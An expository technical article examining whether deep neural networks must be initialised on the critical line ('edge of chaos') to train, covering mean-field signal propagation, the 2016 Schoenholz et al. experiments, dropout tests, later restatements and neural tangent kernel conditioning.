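# Whether deep neural networks must be initialised at the edge of chaos to train

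## Random initialisation, the critical line and what it means to need it

A deep neural network is a function made of many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights start out random. Training changes them in many small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the error on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each step, and the learning rate sets its length. The size of the starting weights matters because if one layer tends to shrink or enlarge a signal, the next layer tends to do the same, and the effect compounds with depth.

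Theory for very wide networks makes this precise by identifying a line of starting values, the critical line or "edge of chaos", on which signals travelling forwards and gradients travelling backwards neither die out nor explode. From this theory and a set of training runs, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Deep Information Propagation* that "arbitrarily deep networks may be trained only sufficiently close to criticality". Ten years later Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, still list criticality among the requirements for controlling how very deep networks learn. How far the conclusion holds depends on the kind of network and on how "trained" is defined.

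### The network and its starting weights

The theory concerns the simplest deep architecture, the fully connected network, in which every neuron of one layer feeds every neuron of the next. Its width N is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth L is the number of layers. Neuron i of layer l+1 computes

hᵢ(l+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ(l)) + bᵢ

Here W stands for the weights, b for the biases (constants that each neuron adds to its sum) and φ for the nonlinear activation function. The sum h is the neuron's pre-activation. The two activation functions that matter most in what follows are the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

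Random initialisation draws each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_b². Dividing by the width N keeps the typical size of a sum of N terms the same at any width. The pair (σ_w², σ_b²) is called the initialisation scale, and it is the only part of the initialisation that the theory varies. A plain network has only these layers. Most modern designs add normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside the network, or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

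### The size of the signal

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated how a signal changes as it passes through such a random network. They begin with a single input and its signal size q, the mean square of the pre-activations in a layer.

Take the values in layer l as given. Each pre-activation in layer l+1 is then a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero. In its variance the products of two different weights average to zero. What remains is σ_w² times the average of φ(hⱼ)² over the N neurons, plus σ_b². Up to this point the result is exact at any width, as Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, points out. The approximation comes next: in a very wide layer, the average over neurons is practically equal to its expected value.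 Since the hⱼ are Gaussian with variance qₗ, this gives

qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over it. Physicists call this kind of replacement a mean-field approximation.

Applying the formula repeatedly brings q to a steady value q*, which the formula leaves unchanged. For tanh this often takes only four layers in the calculations of Poole and colleagues, who checked the formula against simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. If the biases are zero, q* is zero when σ_w² is below 1, and every input shrinks to nothing. When σ_w² is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until they reach the same positive q*. With any non-zero bias variance, there is a single stable q* above zero, because each layer adds its own random biases.

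### Two inputs and the factor χ₁

A steady signal size is not enough for learning. A network that must tell a 3 from an 8 has to carry the difference between the two images to its last layer. The second half of the calculation therefore follows two inputs through the same weights. Let c be the correlation between their pre-activations, which is 1 when the two patterns coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The steps that gave the variance also give the covariance, and dividing by q* turns it into a correlation:

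cₗ₊₁ = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

Here u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian variables, each with variance q*, and their correlation is cₗ. The formula assumes that both inputs have reached the steady signal size, which is reasonable because q settles faster than c. In the tanh networks of Poole and colleagues, correlations took about 20 layers to settle.

The value c = 1 is always a fixed point, since two identical inputs produce identical pre-activations in every layer. The fate of two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point. Differentiating the Gaussian average with respect to the correlation replaces each φ by its derivative φ′ and brings out a factor q*, which cancels the q* in the denominator. At c = 1 the two variables coincide, and the slope is

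χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

When c is close to 1, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − c by χ₁. The squared distance per neuron between the two patterns is 2q*(1 − c), so each layer also multiplies a small squared distance by χ₁. The formula for χ₁ contains φ′² because the activation function multiplies a small change in a pre-activation by its slope φ′, and σ_w² because the change then passes through N random weights of total variance σ_w².

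### Order, chaos and the line between them

In the ordered phase, where χ₁ is below 1, small distances shrink from layer to layer. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, plotted the outputs of random networks in this phase, with 20 layers of 300 neurons, over a square of two-dimensional inputs. The outputs were almost the same for every input.

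When χ₁ is above 1, small distances between inputs grow, and the network is in the chaotic phase. For tanh, the correlation between two distinct inputs converges over many layers to a value c* below 1, however similar they were at the start. In the limit of infinite width and depth, the output therefore jumps between inputs that are arbitrarily close together. The ordered phase also erases information about how similar the inputs were, but does so by driving their correlation to 1.

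The critical line is the set of pairs (σ_w², σ_b²) with χ₁ = 1. Combining this condition with the equation for q* gives the line in closed form, with one point for every steady signal size:

σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′(√q* z)²]  and  σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²]

For tanh, the line starts at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0), where q* = 0, because all pre-activations are then zero and the slope of tanh at zero is 1. Near this end σ_w² grows as 1 + 2q*, while σ_b² grows only as (4/3)(q*)³, so the line stays close to the σ_b² = 0 axis at first and then bends upwards. It passes through (1.95, 0.09). From a point on the line, increasing the weight variance alone leads into the chaotic phase, while increasing the bias variance alone leads into the ordered phase, because both inputs receive the same biases and become more alike. These results are for infinitely wide networks. At finite width the line moves slightly,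 by an amount that Caesar calculated.

Even on the critical line, a network loses some information about how similar two inputs are. When χ₁ = 1, the leading term in the map preserves 1 − c, but the next term, which comes from the curvature of the activation function, still lowers it. Hayou and colleagues proved that 1 − c falls in proportion to 1/l for smooth functions such as tanh. Off the line the loss is exponential, so this slower decay is a large gain in a deep network.

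The end point (1, 0) is the exception. Combette and colleagues show that, for tanh and similar functions, the output correlation there still depends on the input correlation at infinite depth, because the signal becomes small and the network nearly linear. They therefore call only this point "critical", while most of the literature uses the word for the whole line. The drawback of this point is that the signal size shrinks as 1/(2l).

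### Why ReLU has one critical point

ReLU removes half of a symmetric distribution and leaves the other half as it is, so E[φ(√q z)²] is exactly q/2. Its slope is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The two results become

qₗ₊₁ = (σ_w²/2) qₗ + σ_b²  and  χ₁ = σ_w²/2

The factor χ₁ no longer depends on the signal size, and it equals 1 only at σ_w² = 2. At that value any positive σ_b² would make q grow without limit with depth, so σ_b² must be zero and the critical line is reduced to the single point (2, 0). The signal grows without limit when σ_w² is above 2, while below 2, with some bias, it settles and inputs become alike exponentially fast.

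At the critical point, q keeps whatever value it had in the first layer, so there is no common q* that all inputs tend towards. Schoenholz and colleagues left unbounded functions such as ReLU out of their framework because the recursion for q lacks a fixed point in some phases. Hayou and colleagues defined a "weak" edge of chaos to handle this case, and found that 1 − c falls there as 9π²/(2l²), regardless of the two inputs. After 100 layers, 1 − c is about 0.004, which means a correlation of about 0.996. A deep plain ReLU network at its best initialisation scale is therefore still worse at keeping inputs apart than a tanh network on its critical line.

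The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does, has its critical point at σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²). For the logistic sigmoid, which is nonzero at zero, no point on its critical line has an allowed bias variance, according to Caesar.

### How deep a signal reaches

Away from the line, the loss of similarity is exponential, and an exponential has a natural length. Schoenholz and colleagues defined the correlation depth ξ_c through the distance of the correlation from its final value, which falls as e^(−l/ξ_c). In the ordered phase the final value is 1, and after l layers

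1 − cₗ ≈ χ₁ˡ (1 − c₀) = e^(l ln χ₁) (1 − c₀)

Comparing the two exponents gives ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁. The correlation depth is about 9.5 layers when χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 when χ₁ = 0.99. Across 100 layers, the first network multiplies a small squared distance by 0.00003, and the second multiplies it by 0.37. In the chaotic phase, the same reasoning applies around c* instead of 1, with the slope of the correlation map at c* in place of χ₁. ξ_c grows without limit as the critical line is approached from either side.

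How close a network must be to the critical line therefore depends on its depth. If ξ_c should be at least as large as the number of layers, then in the ordered phase a 10-layer network needs χ₁ above 0.905, while a 1,000-layer network needs χ₁ above 0.999. The 2016 claim is about how the allowed range narrows with depth, and it does not tightly restrict shallow networks.

### Why gradients follow the same factor

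Training also needs a signal in the other direction. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, starts at the output and works down. Let δᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of neuron i. The chain rule gives

δᵢ(l) = φ′(hᵢ(l)) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ δⱼ(l+1)

Squaring and averaging the gradient gives the same two factors as before, σ_w² from the weights and E[φ′²] from the slopes. In a network of constant width, the mean squared gradient in layer l is χ₁ times that in layer l+1. Gradients therefore vanish towards the input in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size on the critical line. With χ₁ = 1.1, the mean squared gradient grows about 14,000-fold over a hundred layers.

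The derivation treats the backward-pass weights as independent of the forward-pass weights, although they are the same. To test whether this matters, Schoenholz and colleagues computed gradients in random tanh networks of 240 layers and width 300, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The squared gradients changed exponentially from layer to layer over many orders of magnitude, at rates close to the predicted ones. Caesar explains the agreement more simply. The backward pass uses the same slopes and the transposed weight matrices, and a random matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors.

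In the chaotic phase, the forward and backward length scales no longer match. The backward scale, 1/ln χ₁, measures how quickly gradients explode, while the forward scale, ξ_c, measures how quickly the correlation between two inputs settles. Schoenholz and colleagues show that ξ_c also governs over how many layers the gradients of two examples stay related. They expect this to matter for training, because an update helps many examples only if their gradients have something in common.

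### Where the standard rules lie

Before anyone drew the phase diagram, practitioners had rules for the starting weights, derived from conditions on variances alone. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, assumed that every neuron starts in the linear part of its activation function. Keeping the forward signal constant then requires a weight variance of 1/n_in, and keeping the gradient constant requires 1/n_out, where n_in and n_out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. They compromised on 2/(n_in + n_out), which gives σ_w² = 1 when the widths are equal. LeCun's rule, which uses only n_in, also gives σ_w² = 1. The heuristic that Glorot and Bengio wanted to replace drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives σ_w² = 1/3.

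In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) repeated the argument for ReLU. ReLU halves the mean square of the signal, so the weight variance must double to 2/n. They found that satisfying either the forward or the backward condition is enough in practice. If layer widths differ, the mismatch between the two conditions depends only on the first and last widths, so it does not grow with depth.

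| Rule, with zero biases and equal widths | σ_w² | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older uniform heuristic, still the PyTorch default | 1/3 | ordered, χ₁ = 1/3 | ordered, χ₁ = 1/6 |
| LeCun, Glorot | 1 | end point of the critical line | ordered, χ₁ = 1/2 |
| He | 2 | chaotic | critical point |

The LeCun and Glorot rules are critical only for tanh, and He's rule only for ReLU, while the older heuristic lies in the ordered phase for both functions. Hayou and colleagues note that He's rule coincides with the ReLU critical point even though it was derived without comparing two inputs. The ordered phase includes two kinds of loss. If σ_b² is zero, as in these rules, and σ_w² is too small, distances shrink because the whole signal shrinks. For ReLU, the correlation between two inputs is then no worse than at the critical point, since changing the scale of all the weights only rescales the output.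 With non-zero biases, the signal keeps its size but the differences between inputs disappear, and later rescaling cannot restore them.

### Four meanings of "needed"

He and colleagues also report training results in which the need for the critical scale depended on the network's depth and on the measure of success. They compared their rule, which sets that scale, with Glorot's in convolutional ReLU networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. Under Glorot's rule the squared signal halves in every layer, so after 22 layers the signal is about 2,000 times too small. The 22-layer network still trained under Glorot's rule, but it started more slowly. A 30-layer network trained under He's rule but stalled completely under Glorot's. In a 14-layer network both rules worked, and the final error on the ImageNet photograph collection was 33.90 per cent for Glorot's and 33.82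 per cent for He's.

One way to test whether critical initialisation is necessary is to fix a learning rate, vary the initialisation scale and see which networks lower their training loss within a set number of steps. This comparison is clean, but it favours whichever scale suits the chosen rate. A network whose gradients start a hundred times larger than another's may diverge at a rate that suits the other, yet train well at a smaller rate. The 2016 experiment made this kind of comparison, with a learning rate that depended on the depth and the training algorithm but not on the weight variance.

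Giving each initialisation its own best learning rate is a stricter test, because a network that still fails has a defect that changing the learning rate cannot fix. Either outcome is plausible. Glorot and Bengio's algebra shows that in a linear network with too-small weights, the gradient with respect to the weights is equally small in every layer, since lower layers combine a larger forward signal with a smaller backward one. A single larger learning rate could in principle make up for that, at least in the first steps. If biases hold the forward signal at q*, however, lower layers no longer have a larger forward signal to offset the smaller backward one. Gradients then shrink by a factor of χ₁ per layer towards the input, and a learning rate large enough for the bottom of the network may be far too large for the top. He and colleagues trained their stalled 30-layer network for more epochs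 (passes through the data) without success, but that does not show whether a different learning rate would have worked.

Success can also mean good accuracy on test data that the network has not seen. Schoenholz and colleagues set out to show trainability and did not try to optimise test accuracy. A network may fit its training examples but generalise badly, or start slowly and still catch up with one that started faster, as the 14-layer comparison suggests. Position along the critical line also matters. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports that tanh networks started at different points on the line do not learn equally well within about 100 epochs. Where the weight and bias variances are too large, many neurons saturate (they sit on the flat parts of the tanh curve) and the network learns less well. Starting on the line therefore does not guarantee good learning,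 whether or not it is necessary. The factor χ₁ is also an average over directions, and Combette and colleagues stress that a network can preserve this average while stretching some directions and compressing others.

The recursions above describe only fully connected layers, and each added component changes them, so the requirement may not extend beyond plain networks. Hayou and colleagues analysed a ReLU network in which a skip connection adds each layer's input to its output. With zero biases, its correlations approach 1 at the same slow rate as in a plain ReLU network at the critical point, proportional to 1/l², for every positive weight variance. The skip connection therefore removes the need to choose σ_w² precisely, at least for controlling how quickly inputs become similar.

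## The 2016 experiment behind the claim

Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesised that a random network can train only if information about the inputs reaches the last layer and information about the gradients reaches the first. According to their theory, both happen when the depth L is not much larger than the correlation depth ξ_c, whatever the data. If so, the activation function and the two variances should be enough to predict which networks train.

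### The grid of training runs

To check the prediction, Schoenholz and colleagues trained plain tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers. They varied σ_w² from 1 to 4 and kept σ_b² at 0.05. At that bias variance the critical line lies at σ_w² ≈ 1.76, so most of the range they tested is in the chaotic phase and the rest is in the ordered phase.

The experiment trained networks on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It used both stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and RMSProp. SGD computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and multiplies it by the learning rate to set the change to each weight. RMSProp also divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so that weights with small gradients still move. The search over learning rates ran from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² in factors of ten. Each run lasted a fixed number of steps,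 and the resulting map shows training accuracy against depth and weight variance.

| Data | Algorithm | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 10⁻³ up to about 200 layers, 10⁻⁴ beyond | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | the same | 2,000 |
| MNIST | SGD | the same | 14,000 |
| MNIST | RMSProp | 10⁻⁵ | 300 |

In all four maps, the networks with high training accuracy lay around the critical line, in a region that narrowed with depth. On the first map, the authors drew curves for depths of one to six times ξ_c and found that networks trained up to about 6ξ_c layers. They drew the 6ξ_c curve on the other three maps and saw no obvious dependence on the dataset, the algorithm or the length of training. Networks closer to the line also learned faster. The networks overfitted, reaching 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but 98 per cent on the test data for MNIST and 55 per cent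 for CIFAR-10.

### What six correlation depths allow

In the ordered phase ξ_c equals −1/ln χ₁, so the rule says that a network trains if

L ≲ −6/ln χ₁

This rule allows about 57 layers at χ₁ = 0.9 and about 600 at χ₁ = 0.99. By the same rule, a network of L layers needs a χ₁ of at least e^(−6/L), which is 0.55 for 10 layers, 0.94 for 100 and 0.98 for 300.

With σ_b² = 0.05, a weight variance of σ_w² = 1.5 gives χ₁ ≈ 0.94 and a depth limit of about 95 layers. The LeCun and Glorot value, σ_w² = 1, is critical only with zero biases. Here it gives χ₁ ≈ 0.76 and a limit of about 22 layers. A 300-layer network should train only if σ_w² is between roughly 1.7 and 1.9, about a fifteenth of the range in the grid.

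Over 6ξ_c layers, the distance of the correlation from its final value shrinks by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. In the ordered phase the squared gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the gradient itself becomes about 20 times smaller. Nothing in the theory implies that training should tolerate this much attenuation and no more. Schoenholz and colleagues read the number 6 off their maps and wrote that "it would be interesting to understand why this is the case". In 2019, Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues still called it an "ad-hoc factor" that nobody had explained, in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?*

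The factor of 6 probably depends on how long the networks train. Huang, Xu and colleagues repeated the grid in *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019), for 10 to 250 layers with the same variances and, in their first two maps, the same learning rates. After 2,000 steps of SGD on MNIST, the trainable region extended beyond 6ξ_c. They fitted it better with 12 times the gradient depth 1/|ln χ₁|, which equals 12ξ_c in the ordered phase. They also noticed that the region extends beyond 6ξ_c in the 2016 maps for 2,000 and 14,000 steps.

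Using a factor of 12 instead of 6 would lower the required χ₁ for a 300-layer network from 0.98 to 0.96. The trainable strip would be about twice as wide, but it would still narrow in proportion to 1/L. The narrowing with depth is therefore better established than the factor of 6.

### Dropout as a test between two explanations

Off the critical line, a network loses the correlations between its inputs while its gradients vanish or explode. In the ordered phase, both happen over exactly the same number of layers, so a map of training accuracy cannot show which one prevents training. Schoenholz and colleagues used dropout to separate the two effects.

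Dropout is a method for reducing overfitting that sets a random selection of neuron outputs to zero at each training step. It keeps each output with probability ρ, so 1 per cent dropout means ρ = 0.99. It then divides the kept outputs by ρ, which leaves each output's average value unchanged.

The average square does change. An output survives with probability ρ and its square is then 1/ρ² times as large, so the mean square grows by a factor of 1/ρ. For a single input, dropout therefore acts like an increase of the weight variance from σ_w² to σ_w²/ρ. The squared gradient follows the same rule, and its factor per layer becomes

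χ₁ = (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ′(√q* z)²]

A slightly smaller σ_w² brings this back to 1, so even with dropout there is a weight variance at which gradients keep their size at any depth.

The correlation between two inputs behaves differently, because each input gets its own random selection. In the product of two outputs, the chance that both survive is ρ², and this cancels the division by ρ². The covariance therefore stays as it was while the variances grow. If two inputs are identical at some layer, with a correlation of 1, their correlation one layer later is 1 − h, where

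h = (1 − ρ)(1 − σ_b²/q*)

With 1 per cent dropout near the critical line of the 2016 grid, h is about 0.009. This small loss recurs in every layer, so a correlation of 1 is no longer a fixed point. Correlations instead converge exponentially fast to a value below 1 at every weight variance, so ξ_c is finite everywhere. In a network much deeper than ξ_c, two passes of the same image end up as different as passes of two different images.

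If gradient size set the limit, the right σ_w² would still allow training at any depth, whereas if the loss of correlation set it, no choice of σ_w² would allow training beyond some maximum depth. Schoenholz and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with dropout, at ρ = 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94. Even 1 per cent dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, so stable gradients were not enough to allow training at any depth. ξ_c predicted the trainable region well at all three settings.

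A later calculation gives the size of this limit. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, expanded the correlation map around 1. Let m be the distance of the final correlation from 1, t the amount by which the slope of the map at 1 exceeds 1, and g the map's second derivative there. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the leading terms are

h = (g/2) m² − t m

At t = 0 this gives m = √(2h/g). The slope of the map at the new fixed point is 1 − √(2gh), so ξ_c is about 1/√(2gh). For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, g is about 0.32, so one per cent dropout gives a correlation depth of about 13 layers. Six times that is just under 80 layers, which is close to the limit of about 100 in the 2016 runs, given that the formula keeps only the leading terms.

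Because of the square root, cutting dropout to a quarter only doubles the correlation depth ξ_c, so dropout has to fall a long way before its effect is negligible. For functions with a kink, such as ReLU, ξ_c grows as h^(−1/3), and doubling it requires cutting dropout to an eighth.

### Correlations on one side, gradients on the other

The dropout test shows that the size of the gradients cannot be the only limit, but correlation may not be the only one either. Dropout also adds new noise at every training step, which may make a very deep network harder to train, and the maps of Huang and colleagues suggest that gradients matter in part of the grid.

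Huang and colleagues found that networks with dropout trained up to 12 times the correlation depth or the gradient depth, whichever was smaller. The correlation depth was the smaller of the two at small weight variances and the larger at large ones. Without dropout, the two depths are equal in the ordered phase, but the gradient depth is shorter in the chaotic phase. In that phase, 12 times the correlation depth (12ξ_c) overestimated the trainable depth, while 12 times the gradient depth fitted well. At σ_w² = 4, the edge of the grid, χ₁ is about 1.35, so 12 times the gradient depth is only about 40 layers.

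This affects what we can conclude about initialisation from the grid. A smaller learning rate directly reduces the steps caused by exploding gradients, but changing the learning rate would not obviously restore the differences between inputs once a network has lost them.

Huang and colleagues also questioned the derivation showing that ξ_c governs how many layers the gradients of two inputs stay related for, because it assumes that the forward and backward weights are independent. In simulations with dropout, they found that the product of the two gradients changed by a factor of χ₁ per layer instead. For nonlinear networks, however, they averaged the absolute values of these products. This average stays large even if the signs are random and the gradients are unrelated. The simulations therefore do not show that the gradients stay aligned, so this objection does not refute the original interpretation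 of the dropout test.

### What a shared learning rate leaves open

Schoenholz and colleagues don't report searching for a separate learning rate for each weight variance, so all the networks of the same depth in a map apparently used the same learning rate.

On the chaotic side, this puts networks far from the line at a large disadvantage. In a 100-layer network with σ_w² = 4, the gradient in the first layer is nearly three million times as large as in the last, so a learning rate of 10⁻³ that works on the critical line produces an enormous first step. Failure at this rate is only weak evidence of what would happen at a rate that shrinks with depth. RMSProp evens out the steps between layers, but the problem remains because the output of a chaotic network still reacts very strongly to a small change in an early layer.

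The repeat by Huang and colleagues shows how the comparison can favour networks on the critical line. They first trained networks of width 400 on CIFAR-10, all on the line, and counted the steps needed to reach 25 per cent test accuracy. When they multiplied the learning rate by the depth L, the counts for depths from 50 to 400 fell on a single curve, so the best rate was proportional to 1/L. They then used a rate proportional to 1/L for a whole CIFAR-10 map, including the networks off the line, although the rate had been chosen to suit critical networks and nobody had checked whether it suited the others.

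The ordered side of the grid gives better evidence for a real obstacle. Gradients there are too small in the lower layers, and RMSProp should largely compensate for that. The RMSProp map still showed a limit on this side too, as one would expect if the differences between inputs had already disappeared. But the run lasted only 300 steps. RMSProp changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 10⁻⁵ the total change is about 0.003. A typical starting weight near the critical line is about 0.08 in a layer of 300 neurons. Networks whose weights hardly changed may have needed more time.

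The same doubt applies to every map, because training accuracy after a fixed number of steps does not distinguish slow training from no training. Networks near the line learn faster, but this would be true whether networks farther away train slowly or not at all. The trainable region extends beyond 6ξ_c in the longer runs, so at least some of the networks that failed in the shorter runs were probably just slow to train.

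The grid covers only one activation function and one line through the phase diagram, at σ_b² = 0.05. It therefore leaves out the zero-bias networks that the standard initialisation rules produce. In those networks, too small a weight variance shrinks the whole signal but can leave the correlations between inputs intact.

The grid supports the claim that plain tanh networks with random biases need near-critical initialisation to fit the training data at a given learning rate and within a given number of steps. It does not show that a network initialised away from the critical line would still fail at its own best learning rate. It also does not compare test accuracy between initialisation scales, and it includes no networks with normalisation layers or skip connections. Schoenholz and colleagues suggested that the critical point for fully connected networks governs a broad class of architectures,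 but they called this a "somewhat bold hypothesis" and did not test it.

Some evidence suggests that correlation depth is a poor guide to test accuracy. Fernandez Sarmiento trained six-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent dropout in only three consecutive layers. In his approximation, the position of these layers does not affect how well correlations propagate. Yet moving dropout from the first three layers to the last three raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 39.5 per cent. Fernandez Sarmiento concludes that a calculation at initialisation is not enough to predict how a trained network performs.

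The initialisation scale may hardly matter at moderate depth. Pretorius and colleagues drew 1,120 random designs for ReLU networks with 2 to 20 layers, each with a fixed dataset, width, dropout, training algorithm and learning rate. They trained every design for 500 epochs from the critical scale and from each of ten others, for a total of 12,320 networks. They compared training accuracy after 100 epochs and the best test accuracy. The differences were negligible near the critical scale. The smallest scale did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only the two largest did worse by more than one standard deviation.

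These results are compatible with the 2016 rule, which allows a wide range of scales in shallow networks. But they do not test it directly because, as Pretorius and colleagues note, the weight variance in these ReLU networks does not affect how fast inputs become alike.

### How later papers restated the result

The 2016 paper states the claim in more than one form. Its hypothesis is that the passage of information is "a necessary condition" for training. Its introduction reports that networks are trainable "precisely when" their depth is not much larger than ξ_c, which makes the condition sufficient as well. It also says that very deep networks "can only be trained near the edge of chaos". The words "very deep" and "near" matter because trainable networks lie in a strip around the edge of chaos, and the width of that strip depends on depth.

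Later papers often left out such qualifications. Pretorius and colleagues, who went on to find that the scale had little effect in shallow networks, state the hypothesis for "any neural network". Hayou, Ton and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Pruning at Initialization*, write that according to earlier work "only an initialization on the so-called Edge of Chaos" makes deep fully connected and convolutional networks trainable. Taken literally, this means that no such network in the strip beside the line can be trained. But in their own experiments, they removed some of the weights of tanh networks before training them on MNIST, and reported failures in the ordered phase only in networks with more than 60 layers and more than 40 per cent of the weights removed. They attribute these failures to the removal of an entire layer.

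The reason given for the claim has also changed. "Very deep networks will not train unless initialized critically", write Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, because gradients otherwise explode or vanish exponentially. The dropout test was meant to show that gradient size is not the whole explanation. Later in the paper, Doshi and colleagues give a milder version that is closer to the 2016 result: a network will train if its depth is about some multiple k of the correlation length. They also warn that a network that trains easily may not do well on test data.

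Other papers distinguish between necessary and sufficient conditions. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* calls initialisation along the edge of chaos "a necessary but not sufficient condition for optimal trainability". This is weaker than claiming that a network must start there to train, since a network can train without training as well as possible. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) rejects only sufficiency, noting that being close to the edge "does not guarantee trainability".

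Two papers from 2026 emphasise what criticality makes possible. Combette and colleagues describe a view in the field that starting at criticality is "the best way to guarantee" that correlations propagate and networks train. Caesar writes that initialising on the critical line makes very deep networks trainable without normalisation layers or skip connections, which does not rule out training from other initialisations.

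## Very wide networks on each side of the critical line

The 2016 grid doesn't show whether a network far from the critical line would train at a learning rate chosen for it. In very wide networks, gradient descent follows simple linear equations, so the answer can be calculated. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020) did this for both phases and the line between them in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that deep ordered networks learn too slowly to fit their training data, while deep chaotic networks fit it easily but do no better than chance on new data.

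### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose that a network f takes one gradient step on a training example x′. The step changes the weights, so it also changes the output for every other input x. To first order, the change in f(x) is the learning rate times the error on x′ times

Θ(x, x′) = Σₐ (∂f(x)/∂θₐ) (∂f(x′)/∂θₐ)

where the sum runs over all weights and biases θₐ. This function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its values for all pairs of m training examples form an m × m matrix.

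In an ordinary network this matrix depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that both effects disappear if the width grows without limit while the depth stays fixed. The matrix then has a definite value, which it keeps throughout training. With a squared-error loss, each eigenvector of the matrix is a pattern of errors that the network unlearns independently of the others. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error along eigenvector i by

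1 − ηλᵢ

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. Directions with large eigenvalues are therefore quick to learn. The error shrinks only if ηλᵢ lies between 0 and 2, so the largest stable learning rate is 2/λ_max. In 10-layer networks with a range of weight variances, Xiao and colleagues found that training broke down at a fixed multiple of 1/λ_max, as expected, although their definitions leave it unclear whether the multiple was 2 or 4.

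The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and the smallest then determines how long training takes. At a learning rate of 1/λ_max, the slowest-shrinking part of the error is multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step, where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number, so the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to κ. Changing a single learning rate does not change κ, so a very large κ is a defect of the initialisation itself. Xiao and colleagues use κ as their measure of trainability.

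### How the kernel changes with depth

The kernel of a network with l+1 layers follows from that of a network with l layers:

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) + sₗ(x, x′) Θₗ(x, x′)

K is the covariance of the pre-activations for the two inputs, and equals the contribution of the newest layer's weights and biases. The factor s multiplies the contributions of the layers below. It equals σ_w² E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)], the slope of the correlation map at the current correlation.

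For a single input at the steady signal size, K equals q* and s equals χ₁. The diagonal entries of the matrix are then a geometric series:

pₗ = q* (1 + χ₁ + … + χ₁ˡ⁻¹) = q* (χ₁ˡ − 1)/(χ₁ − 1)

In a deep network the correlation between any two distinct inputs tends to the same value, so the off-diagonal entries also tend to a common value, r. A matrix with p on the diagonal and r everywhere else has one eigenvalue p + (m − 1)r, for the direction in which all outputs rise or fall together. The other m − 1 eigenvalues equal p − r and belong to differences between examples. The condition number is therefore

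κ = 1 + m r/(p − r)

In the ordered phase, all inputs become alike, and p and r both tend to q*/(1 − χ₁). The gap p − r shrinks in proportion to l χ₁ˡ, so the condition number grows in proportion to χ₁⁻ˡ/l. At χ₁ = 0.9, this factor is about 376 for 100 layers and about 7 million for 200. The full condition number is larger, since it also contains the number of examples and a constant that depends on the data. The largest stable learning rate hardly changes with depth, so training does not diverge, but the time the network takes to learn to distinguish its examples grows exponentially with depth.

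On the critical line, the diagonal entries are p = l q*. For a smooth function such as tanh, the correlation gap falls as 1/l, so the slope s is about 1 − 2/l. Inserting r = a l q* into the recursion gives a = 1 − 2a, so r is a third of p, and the condition number tends to (m + 2)/2 as depth grows. For ReLU at its critical point, the slope is about 1 − 3/l, r is a quarter of p, and the limit is (m + 3)/3. The condition number can be large (its limit is 501 for tanh with 1,000 examples), but it stays bounded as layers are added.

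In the chaotic phase, the diagonal entries grow as χ₁ˡ. The off-diagonal entries stay finite because the slope of the correlation map at its fixed point c*, written χ_c*, is below 1. The matrix therefore approaches a huge multiple of the identity matrix, and its condition number tends to 1. The network then learns all directions equally fast, but training is stable only at a tiny learning rate. At χ₁ = 1.1, every 100 extra layers reduce the largest stable rate by a factor of about 14,000.

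| At large depth l, with m examples | Ordered | Critical line (tanh) | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_max | tends to m q*/(1 − χ₁) | (m + 2) q* l/3 | grows as χ₁ˡ |
| Other eigenvalues | fall as l χ₁ˡ | 2 q* l/3 | grow as χ₁ˡ |
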